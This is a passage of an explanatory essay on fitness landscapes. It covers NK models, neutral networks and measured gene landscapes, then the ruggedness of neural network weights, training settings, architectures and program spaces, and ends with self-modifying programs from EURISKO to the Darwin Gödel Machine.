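The difference arises because neighbouring designs share more of their score. If all choices can interact, switching one more choice to state 1 keeps every coefficient that already counted and adds an equal number of new ones. The correlation between the scores before and after the switch is about 0.71, compared with zero in the NK model with K = N − 1. The expected number of peaks is about 1.5^(N+1)/(N + 1), compared with 2^N/(N + 1) in that NK model. The number still grows exponentially, but by a factor of roughly 1.5 for each extra choice rather than 2.

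The number of peaks depends more on the kind of interaction between choices than on the amount. Two choices are complements if adopting one increases the gain from adopting the other. Rahmandad finds that when all choices are complements, a landscape rarely has more than two peaks, and the number of peaks declines as N grows. A landscape with many peaks therefore needs conflicting interactions, where a choice helps in some combinations and hurts in others.

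A landscape with few peaks can still be hard to search. The furniture maker's choices are all complements and its landscape has only two peaks, but small steps can still leave it on the lower one.

Innovation may also smooth a landscape over time. Rahmandad simulated this by redrawing some of the coefficients and keeping the new values when they improved performance. Complementarity rose and the number of peaks fell, sometimes to one. This could explain why many industries eventually settle on a single dominant design.

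A defender of the NK model can reply that Rahmandad's formula can reproduce any NK landscape. For three choices, this means solving eight equations for eight coefficients. But reproducing a very rugged landscape takes coefficients that cancel one another almost exactly, and random draws rarely produce them. The disagreement is therefore about which coefficients are typical of real firms, and neither Rahmandad's coefficients nor Kauffman's tables are measurements.

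Rahmandad's peak counts also depend on how the modeller codes the choices. They are much lower if each choice ranges from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, whereas relabelling the states of an NK landscape doesn't change the number of peaks. Neither model gives a reliable estimate of how many peaks a real firm faces, but in both, interdependence can create more than one.

### What the model leaves out of a firm

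Other critics think the NK model describes firms poorly, however the modeller fills the tables. It gives each design a single score, while a firm may care about profit, safety and reputation. The landscape stays fixed, the list of choices never changes, and rivals have no effect. The results are also averages over thousands of random landscapes, so they may not apply to any particular firm.

Some of these omissions could make the model too optimistic. Suppose a firm on a fully random landscape has ten neighbouring designs and ranks in the middle. If designs are judged on one score, the firm has about a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck. If it ranks in the middle on two unrelated scores and accepts only changes that improve both, the chance rises to about one in 18. But a firm that attends first to one score and then to the other may leave a peak where it would otherwise have stayed permanently.

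Defenders of the model reply that it isolates a mechanism. Levinthal's simulation shows that interdependence and local search are enough to make organizations get stuck on local peaks, and more detail would make it harder to see why.

Researchers have also relaxed the model's assumptions one at a time. Bisilkas added rivals, and *Searching, Shaping, and the Quest for Superior Performance* lets firms reshape the landscape. In *Search and Performance in Ecosystems*, Zeijen, Marengo and Brusoni (2023) let the interdependence vary, because digital technology allows firms to redesign how the parts of a product fit together. In biology, Kauffman and Sonke Johnsen linked the landscapes of different species in 1991, so that a change in one species alters the fitness of the others. In recent simulations of small linked landscapes, the links generally made it harder for a species to reach its best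 design.

Critics reply that the basic model would not need these extensions if it were adequate. They also point to published simulations that left out essential parts of the theory they were meant to test. The defence is strong for a general claim, such as that local search can stall without any managerial error, but weak for advice to a particular firm, which may depend on what the model omits.

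The fixed list of choices is harder to defend. Kauffman himself later argued that nobody can list all the relevant possibilities in advance. One of his examples is a screwdriver, which has an indefinite number of uses that people discover only as new situations arise. Similarly, a furniture maker in 1960 could not have listed online sales as a possible sales channel.

Each new choice gives every existing design at least one more neighbour. On a fully random landscape with ten choices, a peak is the best of 11 designs. If an eleventh choice appears and the old scores stay the same, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the new neighbour is better and the design is no longer a peak. A single unforeseen choice would therefore free few firms from their peaks, but a long series of them could free many. The claim that a firm is on a local peak applies only to the choices somebody has thought of.

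### Level paths

In *Neutrality in Technological Landscapes*, Lobo, Miller and Fontana (2004) observe that firms in market economies innovate routinely, while simulated firms soon stop, which seems to contradict Levinthal's model. Their explanation is that many changes don't noticeably affect performance. In the standard NK model, two designs almost never have the same score, so almost every change raises or lowers performance.

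Biologists call a connected set of designs with equal scores a neutral network. A searcher can drift along it without getting worse until it comes to a design next to a better one. Lobo and colleagues give the example of refactoring, in which programmers rewrite code without changing what the program does. The new code may be much easier to extend.

Lobo and colleagues added level moves to the NK model by dividing the scores into 10 to 25 equal bands and letting a firm make any change that didn't take it to a lower band. The designs had 100 parts with three states each, and they ran 1,000 searches for each combination of settings. On smooth and moderately rugged landscapes, allowing level moves made searches slower than ordinary hill climbing and usually led to worse designs. On the most rugged landscapes, where the correlation between the scores of neighbouring designs was only 0.2, it led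 to better ones.

An intermediate number of bands worked best on these rugged landscapes. With 100 parts, the standard deviation of fitness across designs is only about 0.03, so a fitness band 0.1 wide covers a large share of all designs, and the firm has almost nothing to guide its moves among them.

*Memory and Organizational Evolvability in a Neutral Landscape* (Jain and Kogut, 2013) illustrates drifting with three choices and fitness bands 0.2 wide. A hill climber that starts at 000 (fitness 0.47) stops at the local peak 001 (0.59). A drifting firm can continue to 011 (0.55) and 010 (0.42), which are in the same band as 001, and then move up to the global peak at 110 (0.79).

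Fitness falls from 0.59 to 0.42 along this path. The path seems level only because the firm can't detect the difference, so the method is close to accepting a small decline. It would not help the furniture maker at 000, where changing any one decision causes a loss too large to overlook.

Drifting also takes time. Jain and Kogut simulated firms with ten choices for 250 periods and found that drifting eventually raised average fitness by between 1% and 5%. They then charged firms 0.5 for each move, equal to one period's earnings from a design with a fitness of 0.5, and discounted future earnings by 5% a year. With both changes, drifting firms were worth less than ordinary hill climbers at every level of interdependence tested.

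Memory reduced the waste, because firms that remembered their last 25 designs avoided trying them again and, when stuck, could go back to an opportunity they had passed over. At K = 4 they were worth more than one and a half times as much as drifting firms without memory, even when they misremembered up to a quarter of the details. Jain and Kogut conclude that firms need both drifting and memory to keep improving. But both groups were drifting, so this comparison doesn't establish that drifting with memory is more profitable than ordinary hill climbing.

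Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, review what biologists have learned about level paths. One result extends the rule that a design on a fully random landscape is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). If each neutral network receives a random score and borders ε others, its probability of being a peak is

1 / (ε + 1)

A neutral network that borders 100 others has only a one in 101 chance of being a peak. Large neutral networks therefore make peaks rarer if they border many different networks.

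However, a search can spend so long on a large neutral network that it is effectively trapped. In a computer model of how body shapes develop, 68% of climbs ended on a local peak, and the other 32% were still wandering on a neutral network after a million steps. Biologists call such networks entropic traps and consider them easier to escape than peaks.

### Many peaks with few traps

Until recently, biologists could measure only small parts of a landscape. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured a much larger part. They edited nine DNA letters in a gene that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to make an essential enzyme. Each letter has four possible states, so there are 4^9 = 262,144 variants. The researchers grew the bacteria with an antibiotic that attacks the enzyme, and calculated the fitness of 99.7% of the variants from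 how common each was before and after this growth.

About 93% of the variants made an enzyme that didn't work. The researchers removed the nonworking variants that were surrounded by others like them, then analysed the largest connected group of those remaining, which had 135,178 variants. It contained 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the natural gene and only 74 counted as high.

If every peak were equally likely to attract a population, about 14% of populations would reach a high one. In simulations of evolution on the measured landscape, more than 75% did. The high peaks had far larger basins of attraction. Papkou and colleagues define a basin as all the variants from which at least one uphill path leads to the peak, so a variant can belong to several basins. The median basin contained 28 variants for low peaks and 93,597 (69% of the landscape) for high peaks.

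The uphill paths were also short. The shortest path from a variant to a high peak averaged 6.65 steps, compared with 6.06 if every step led directly towards the peak. Populations had many uphill paths available, but chance largely determined which high peak they reached.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulation and got almost the same result, 76.4%. But they found that the landscape is much smoother than a fully random one, whereas Papkou and colleagues thought it had about as many peaks. When Li and Zhang shuffled the scores among all the variants, the real landscape had 8.7% as many peaks as the shuffled versions. When they shuffled scores only among the variants with a working enzyme, the figure was 35%.

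They also examined landscapes from five other experiments, on other genes and proteins. The share of climbs that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97% across the six. On NK landscapes with nine four-state parts, it fell to 25% at K = 8. All the real landscapes were easier to search than the most rugged NK landscapes, but on some of them most climbs still ended on lower peaks.

High peaks are also scarce on other landscapes. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks on each of three landscapes of DNA sites that help switch genes on and off. Only 3% to 8% of these peaks regulated genes more strongly than the natural site. A population's fate depends on how many climbs end at those few peaks.

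Climbs can miss even a high peak with a large basin, because at any step they can leave the path to it for one that leads to a lower peak. Srivastava and colleagues report that, on a large, fully random landscape with four states per part, an average peak can be reached by some uphill path from about 53% of all designs. Yet in Li and Zhang's simulations, only about a quarter of climbs on fully random landscapes ended on the highest 14% of peaks.

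A landscape with fewer peaks can even be harder to cross by uphill steps alone. If K stays small while the number of parts grows, an NK landscape has a much smaller share of peaks than a fully random one. But the chance that any uphill path connects two distant designs falls towards zero, because small groups of interacting parts block the way whatever the rest of the design looks like. On a fully random landscape, such a path very probably exists if the second design is sufficiently fitter than the first.

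Biologists also use a model called Rough Mount Fuji, which adds random noise to a steady slope towards one design. On large landscapes, even a slight slope makes that design very likely to be reachable. A real technology could resemble this model if most changes have a similar effect in every design and interactions only add irregularities.

These results weaken the argument that a landscape with many peaks leads to poor designs, but they come from genes. Li and Zhang's six landscapes each cover between 4 and 15 sites in a molecule, and the populations that climbed them were simulated. Nobody has measured every combination of a firm's choices in the same way.

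### Peaks depend on the moves

The gene that Papkou and colleagues studied also shows why a peak count is meaningless without specifying which changes count as one step. The nine DNA letters encode three of the enzyme's amino acids. Each DNA variant has 27 neighbours if a step changes one letter, but each version of the enzyme would have 57 if a step could replace any one amino acid with any other. Changing one letter can produce only some of these replacements, so a version that is a peak for natural mutation may not be a peak for an engineer who can make all of them.

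Extra moves don't always improve the result. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations on Rough Mount Fuji landscapes in which the number of possible states for each part increased. The number of uphill paths to the global peak grew, but the estimated probability of reaching it fell because the number of paths leading elsewhere grew faster.

Another kind of move is recombination, the biologists' term for combining parts of two designs. It can speed up a search if it exchanges whole groups of interacting parts, but splitting those groups breaks up good combinations and can leave a population stuck.

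Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose measuring ruggedness by where searches end. Their measure, navigational ruggedness, is

R = 1 − Σ (probability of reaching a peak × its fitness relative to the global peak)

The sum covers all peaks. R is 0 if every search reaches the global peak, and it rises as more searches end on lower ones. R can be high even on a landscape with few peaks if most searches end on the low ones.

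The furniture maker's lower peak has 87.5% of the fitness of the higher one. With steepest climbing, half of the searches end on each peak, so R is about 0.06. With random uphill steps, 69% reach the higher peak and R falls to about 0.04, although the landscape has the same two peaks. If the firm can change all three parts in one move and keeps searching until nothing better is available, only one peak remains and R is 0.

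Ruggedness thus depends on both the designs and the moves allowed between them, and the number of peaks doesn't measure how badly a search will do. Anyone who claims that a firm or a self-improving program will get stuck has to specify which changes it can make and how it chooses among them, and find out how far its final designs fall short of the best one.

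## How rugged is the space of AI designs? Evidence since 2014

An AI system could change itself in three places, each with different allowed steps. It could adjust its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it does. It could change the network's architecture or training settings. Or it could rewrite the programs around the network, including its own harness, the code that controls a model's prompts, tools, memory and search. Researchers know most about the landscape of weights and least about the landscape of programs.

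### Weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on a set of examples. Because lower loss is better, the equivalent of a local peak is a local minimum. The weights vary continuously, and the training program can calculate in one pass how a small change to each would affect the loss. It then adjusts them all slightly to reduce the loss, a procedure called gradient descent. Levinthal's organizations would have to test each change separately.

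Researchers once expected this search to get stuck. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recount that in the late 1980s and early 1990s most people worked with small networks, which trained unreliably. This is partly why the field turned to methods whose loss has a single minimum. But people who trained larger networks noticed that separate runs reached very similar performance.

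In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues proposed that the level points where gradient descent slows down are usually saddles rather than local minima. A level point is a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction. If the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, the point is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and there is a way down. If each direction were equally likely to go up or down, a level point with 20 directions would have about a one in a million chance of being a minimum, and modern networks have far more than 20 directions.

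The directions are not really independent coin tosses, but physicists had shown that for random smooth functions, level points with high loss almost always have many downhill directions, and local minima are common only near the lowest possible loss. For much the same reason, a mediocre design on a fully random NK landscape is rarely a peak. Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks trained on shrunken images, and found that level points with higher loss did have more downhill directions. They also found that the ground around these points is nearly flat. Training can be slow there for a long time, so a run that seems to have reached a local minimum may only be near a saddle.

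Choromanska and colleagues compared networks with spin glasses, physicists' models of magnets whose atoms interact randomly. A spin glass closely resembles an NK landscape because its energy is a sum of random terms that each depend on H atoms, much as each contribution in the NK model depends on K + 1 parts. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the loss of a network with H layers of weights has the same form. In very large systems of this kind, nearly all local minima lie in a band just above the global minimum.

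The band widens as H grows. By the formulas Choromanska and colleagues use, the worst minima in the band achieve 98.5% of the best possible reduction from the average loss when H = 3, 89% when H = 10 and 73% when H = 100. More interdependence therefore leaves the search further from the best result, as in the NK model.

They also trained 1,000 networks with a single hidden layer of between 25 and 500 units to recognize handwritten digits. The smaller networks often ended in poor minima, while the larger ones reached more similar results. Finding the lowest minimum also mattered less in the larger networks, because the correlation between training loss and loss on new examples fell from 0.76 with 25 units to 0.41 with 500.

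The spin-glass comparison has not proved accurate as a description of real networks. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended it to more kinds of network but called its assumptions very strong and found both strengths and weaknesses. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer tries to derive an explicit link between networks and spin glasses, and instead uses spin-glass-like functions as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

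*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) gave more direct evidence. Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of image-recognition networks from different random starts. Averaging the weights of two good networks usually gave a bad one. For one architecture, the averaged network had an error rate of 90%, no better than guessing among the ten types of image. But they could connect the two original networks by a path with a single bend, along which the error rate hardly changed.

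Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths independently. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones and adjusted each to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that the networks didn't slide toward the ends. They added more networks where the loss was still high. The two trained networks did differ, since at most 70% of the images they misclassified were the same. The training loss stayed almost constant along the paths, although the error rate on new images rose slightly.

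These paths resemble the neutral networks that biologists study. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found that the paths belong to larger regions of low loss that join many trained networks. However, a level path between two good networks doesn't show that a better one can be reached, and the researchers needed both networks before they could find the path.

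Work from 2026 partly supports this picture. *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima* extends the result to networks that physicists use to represent quantum states. But *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* describes a network that gets trapped behind a barrier. Grokking is when a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has mastered its training examples.

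The trapped network escapes through noise. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so some steps raise the overall loss. Larger steps and smaller batches make more noise. The experimenters varied the step size and found that the logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with batch size divided by step size, as it would for a particle that heat shakes out of a hollow. A modest reduction in noise can therefore make escape take many times longer. Local minima can still trap a network, but in large networks they rarely seem to limit performance.

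### Training settings

Gradient descent improves the weights of a given network on given data, but it doesn't show whether a different network or training method would have done better. Researchers usually have to train again and compare the results to find out, which makes the search for better designs much more like Levinthal's.

Hyperparameters are the settings of a training procedure, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the number of examples in a batch. In *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, Pushak and Hoos (2022) examined eight hyperparameter landscapes, some of which also included choices of architecture. Four came from a small neural network trained on four datasets, with 62,208 combinations of settings for each. For XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, they trained more than two million models themselves, which took 14.7 years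 of processor time.

Pushak and Hoos first varied one setting at a time and held the others at their best values. Of the 45 resulting curves, 44 were consistent with a single peak. The exception was a setting of XGBoost whose middle value did far worse than the values on either side. When they tested 21 values instead of three, the valley disappeared. Four of the five original runs at the middle value had exceeded a time limit because the computer was busy, and the researchers' program had recorded each as a complete failure.

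Of the 208 surfaces produced by varying two settings together, 198 were consistent with a single peak, and seven of the ten exceptions involved the same XGBoost setting. The full landscapes also had one peak or were very close to having just one. A search that started from the worst combination and tuned each setting once, in random order, usually ended at a combination statistically tied with the best.

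The settings interact, but mostly in ways that leave a single peak. The University of British Columbia's *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes* compares them to a cake recipe, in which a shorter baking time makes up for a slightly too hot oven. The best time depends on the temperature, but a cook who adjusts one and then the other still gets a good cake.

Huang and Li (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*. They studied more than 1,500 landscapes, covering six types of model, 63 datasets and 11 million combinations of settings. Most landscapes were smooth and had one peak or nearly so. Some, especially those for decision trees, had up to dozens of peaks, but the lower peaks had small basins of attraction. The landscapes became flatter near the best settings, so a search could continue there without finding much improvement.

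Neither study included the kind of network behind current language models. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) tested one in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, although it had only 33 million weights. They trained it and two other networks, each with 1,024 random combinations of settings. Around the best settings, the landscape was close to a smooth bowl, with some random variation between runs. The bowl covered 44% of the combinations for the language model, and 57% and 34% for the other two networks.

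Even a smooth bowl becomes slow to search at random. Apart from the variation between runs, the share of combinations that beat the current one is proportional to

(distance from the best possible loss)^(d/2)

where d is the effective number of settings. With d = 4, every time the search halves this distance, better combinations become four times rarer. This resembles the slowdown in McNerney and colleagues' model of falling costs, and it occurs without any local peaks.

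### How the choice of settings smooths the result

These landscapes may look smoother than the space an AI system would have to search, because researchers choose settings they already know to be useful and ranges they expect to work. Outside those ranges, the landscape can be much rougher. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who found an intricate, fractal-like boundary between settings where training succeeds and settings where it fails.

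Coarse grids can also hide peaks. Ten of the eleven XGBoost settings had only three values each, and three points in a row can include at most two peaks. In a dissertation on automated machine learning, Pimenta found that larger search spaces tend to be more rugged by one measure.

These studies probably missed at least one known valley. As a model becomes more complex, its error on new data typically falls, then rises as the model begins to memorize its training examples. In many networks, the error falls again if the model keeps growing, and ends up lower than before. Someone who enlarged a model in small steps and stopped when it got worse would never reach this better region. Pushak and Hoos think most of their landscapes lie entirely on one side of the valley. The valley may be narrow enough that a single large increase in size would jump over it.

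Engineers probably created some of the smoothness. A setting is useful to them partly because they can adjust it without redesigning everything else. Levinthal and Warglien similarly suggest that firms reduce interdependence through standard interfaces. An AI system that changed only these settings would also search a smooth landscape, but it would be limited to designs that people had already made easy to reach.

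### Architecture

The landscape seems to be more rugged for changes to a network's structure. Pushak and Hoos describe a 2020 experiment in which Rodrigues and colleagues compared three kinds of change to image-recognition networks. The landscape was smoothest for changes to the training settings and most rugged for changes to the pattern of connections.

Huang and Li found considerably more local peaks on landscapes of architectures than on those of training settings. They used public benchmarks, for which other researchers had already trained every network and recorded its score. One of these, NAS-Bench-201, contains 15,625 networks. Each network has six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations, so a network has 24 neighbours that differ from it in one connection.

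Simple local search has nevertheless done well on such benchmarks. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) states this result in its title, and Colin White and colleagues also studied local search in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020). This success is compatible with the earlier finding if the better peaks have large basins, as they did for the bacterial gene that Papkou and colleagues measured.

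Small benchmarks also make it easy to restart a search. A climb of five steps that checks all 24 neighbours each time needs about 120 trials, so ten climbs from different starts need about 1,200, or 8% of the whole collection. If only one climb in five reached a good peak, ten climbs would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. Each trial on the benchmark only looks up a recorded score, whereas a developer of a large model would have to pay for a training run. A method that relies on many restarts could therefore do well on the benchmark but be too expensive in practice.

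The benchmarks restrict the designs too. All the networks in NAS-Bench-201 share an overall plan, so no search of it could find a fundamentally different kind of network. The benchmark's landscapes are similar for three sets of ordinary images, but Huang and Li found considerable differences for problems from biomechanics and computational physics.

### Programs and prompts

The ruggedness of a landscape of programs depends heavily on who or what makes the edits. Consider a line of Python that calculates an average from two whole numbers:

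`return total / count`

Replacing any one character of a working 20-character program with another keyboard character gives 1,880 variants. By a rough count, only about two dozen run, and nearly all of those return the wrong answer. Most of the others contain a misspelled word. An editor that changes one character at a time will therefore almost always break a working program, even if a much better program exists.

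A programmer moves through the same programs by making several changes at once. If the name `count` appears in three places, changing only one of them to `items` breaks the program, much as hiring craftsmen alone hurt the furniture maker, but changing all three together leaves it working as before. A larger edit, such as replacing a slow search through a list with a lookup table, can alter dozens of characters and still be a single step for someone who has the idea.

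Language models can make edits of this kind. A program's neighbourhood then has no fixed boundary, since a model might propose almost any change, but some proposals are far more likely. In practice, a program is on a local peak if the model is unlikely to propose anything better before the search runs out of attempts. If one proposal in 1,000 is an improvement, a search with 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A better model or a more helpful prompt might propose the same improvement once in ten attempts. The program would then no longer be on a local peak, although neither it nor its test had changed.

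An experiment in *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) shows how much the prompt can matter. It used the method of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs after seeing earlier ones. The experiment compared the usual method with two variants on five tasks. One variant hid the earlier programs' scores from the model, and the other showed it randomly chosen programs instead of the best ones.

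| Task | Best programs, with scores | Best programs, scores hidden | Random programs, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimization | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Symbolic regression | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving differential equations | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Efficient convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores made little difference, but using random examples lowered the final result by 9% to 46%. Each comparison used the same language model, tasks and tests. The examples changed which programs the model was likely to write next, which affected how far the search got.

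Jiang and colleagues describe the landscape of programs as highly irregular. Programs vary in length and structure, so there is no natural measure of distance between them, and a small mistake can make a program fail completely. They base this argument on the nature of programs, not on a count of peaks. It applies less to edits that respect a program's meaning, because these avoid many of the failures. But the paper also warns that a model given only the current program tends to repeat similar changes and so can get stuck even when better programs exist.

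Small errors probably do less harm in prompts than in code. A model can usually follow an instruction that contains a misspelled word, while a misspelled variable name can stop a program. A harness combines several kinds of landscape, since it contains instructions in ordinary language, program code, and numerical settings such as how many times to retry a failed task. A single measure of its ruggedness would mean little unless we knew which of these the editor could change.

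Such a landscape is hard to measure, partly because nobody can list all the neighbours of a prompt or a program. Researchers have to sample them, and Ombaso, Bosman and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* that different sampling methods can give different views of the same problem. Samples from one language model would describe the landscape for that model and prompt, and another model might face a much smoother or rougher one.

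Random variation in scores can also make a landscape look more rugged than it is. If a harness solves half of its tasks, its score on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of five percentage points. When the real differences between neighbouring harnesses are much smaller than that, their measured scores are close to independent random draws. A perfectly smooth landscape would then look like the fully random case of the NK model, with many peaks that vanish when someone repeats the test. In Lourie and colleagues' image-recognition experiment, repeated training runs with the same good settings varied by only about 0.12 percentage points, which makes the smoothness they found more believable.

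### Changing everything together

None of these measurements covers changing the training method, data and architecture together at full scale, though such changes might matter most to a developer of leading AI models. The landscape could be smooth when only one of the three varies and still be rugged when all three do, because a new architecture may need different data or a different training method before its advantages appear. The furniture maker's new product likewise needed a new workforce and sales channel.

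Some small-scale evidence suggests that AI design choices interact. *DHA* (2021) presents a method that simultaneously chooses a network's architecture, its training settings and the artificial alterations to its training images. The resulting networks did better on new images than those from a version that made the choices one after another. Interdependent choices would produce this result, but it doesn't show how many local peaks there are.

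Developers can test ideas on small models first, and Huang and Li's results suggest that tests using less compute can be informative. For most of the models they studied, the ranking of settings after training on a tenth of the data correlated above 0.85 with the ranking after training on all of it. Lourie and colleagues also describe a way to define settings such as the learning rate so that the best value stays the same as a model grows. These methods help with changes whose effects are similar at every scale. They would mislead a developer about a combination that works only in a large model, because the small version would perform worse than the existing design.

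Checking directly would be extremely expensive. If a design involves just 20 two-way choices, changing one or two of them gives 210 other designs, and each would need a full training run.

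## Programs that rewrite their own code, from EURISKO to 2026

Nobody has mapped the landscape of AI programs, but since the late 1970s researchers have built programs that search parts of it by editing themselves. EURISKO, the best-known early one, edited rules of thumb that its author had first written by hand. Recent ones use a language model to rewrite the harness around that same model but leave the model's weights fixed, so they explore only part of what an AI developer could change.

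### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived EURISKO in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that discovered mathematical concepts. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP and made new concepts by changing the code of old ones. It used hand-written rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which changes to try and which results to keep. According to *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), AM at first seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

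*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) traces AM's limit to its heuristics. AM could open up a new field of mathematics but couldn't discover the powerful new heuristics that the field required. The obvious remedy was to let the program edit heuristics the way it edited concepts, but this was much harder than expected. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the edited heuristics were almost always useless and often worse.

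Lenat's explanation is that LISP is closely related to mathematics, so one step of the search, a small change to the code for a mathematical concept, often gives another sensible concept. For example, replacing multiplication with addition in a function that multiplies a number by itself turns squaring into doubling. A heuristic written as one large piece of LISP is not closely related to its code in this way, so a small change usually ruins it.

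He therefore designed a language that divides each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot usually gave another meaningful heuristic. The new language put more of the good heuristics a single step away from those the program already had, though it did not make any heuristic better. Language models later had much the same effect on programs, putting more of the good ones a single step away from existing code.

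EURISKO had its best-known success in a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget and under more than a hundred pages of rules. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 huge ships were best, and most players entered fleets like that. EURISKO started from a similar fleet, altered it, simulated battles between the variants, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It ended with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missiles, and won the national tournament in 1981. After the organizers changed the rules, EURISKO won again in 1982 with mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

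Much of the improvement came gradually, with each fleet beating the one before. The experts' favoured design was therefore probably not a local peak, since modest changes led from it to something much better, and the experts had just stopped looking. Lenat did expect local peaks, however. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, he treated the cycle as the equivalent of a local maximum, and the program tried a very different design next.

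EURISKO's gains slowed. It ran out of things to try in the war game, and after some days it merged what was left of that task list into its list for games in general. About 500 hours of work on set theory and number theory produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to either field. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find. He had also hoped the program would improve its own control code, but those edits always caused bugs.

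EURISKO's share of the success is uncertain. After about every 12 hours of computing, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first tournament and EURISKO 40%. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats a criticism from 1987 that the program relied on its user to judge its output and prune unproductive heuristics. EURISKO is therefore weak evidence of how far a program can climb when guided only by its own test scores.

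### Proof instead of testing

In theory, a program could avoid bad changes by proving in advance that each change is good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility, a measure of its expected future success. It searches for proofs and rewrites its code only after proving that making the change now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

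A keep-if-better loop tests a proposed change and keeps it only if it has a higher measured score than the current design. A Gödel machine instead compares the change with everything the current design might still achieve, including any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine's rewrites are globally optimal, with "no local maxima".

In the furniture maker example, steepest climbing moves at once from design 100 to the lower peak, 000, and stays there. A Gödel machine would make this move only if it could prove that moving was better than staying at 100 and continuing to search, which keeps open the route to the best design, 111.

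The guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it has too little time. It could therefore keep a poor design indefinitely, even if a single change would improve it without crossing a fitness valley.

For programs built around language models, such proofs are out of reach in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that adding a testing tool to a program that writes code might help or might confuse the model, depending on the model's training and the task. Their system tests each change on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. They acknowledge that a search based on tests can get stuck on a local peak, and they added an archive for this reason.

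### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads, writes and runs code to complete a task. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) did the rewriting. It could change only the agent's Python code, not its own weights.

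The archive starts with this one agent, and each iteration adds at most one more:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and so are agents with fewer working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The system has the parent's benchmark records analysed to find a feature worth adding.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
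4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench go on to a total of 200.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it still works, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed, so the agents could not rewrite them.

The first agent solved 20.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python software. After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%. About half of the 80 rewrites produced an agent that could still edit code. The successful changes included letting the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to choose the best attempt.

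In the line of descent from the first agent to the best one, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both. If the declines were not measurement errors, the search crossed two valleys. This doesn't show that it had to cross them, because there might have been other routes.

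Zhang and colleagues ran three other versions for comparison. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has coding tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | Where the next edit starts | Which agent makes the edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | any agent in the archive | the selected agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | any agent in the archive | always the first agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
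| Greedy | the best agent so far | the selected agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | the latest working agent | the selected agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

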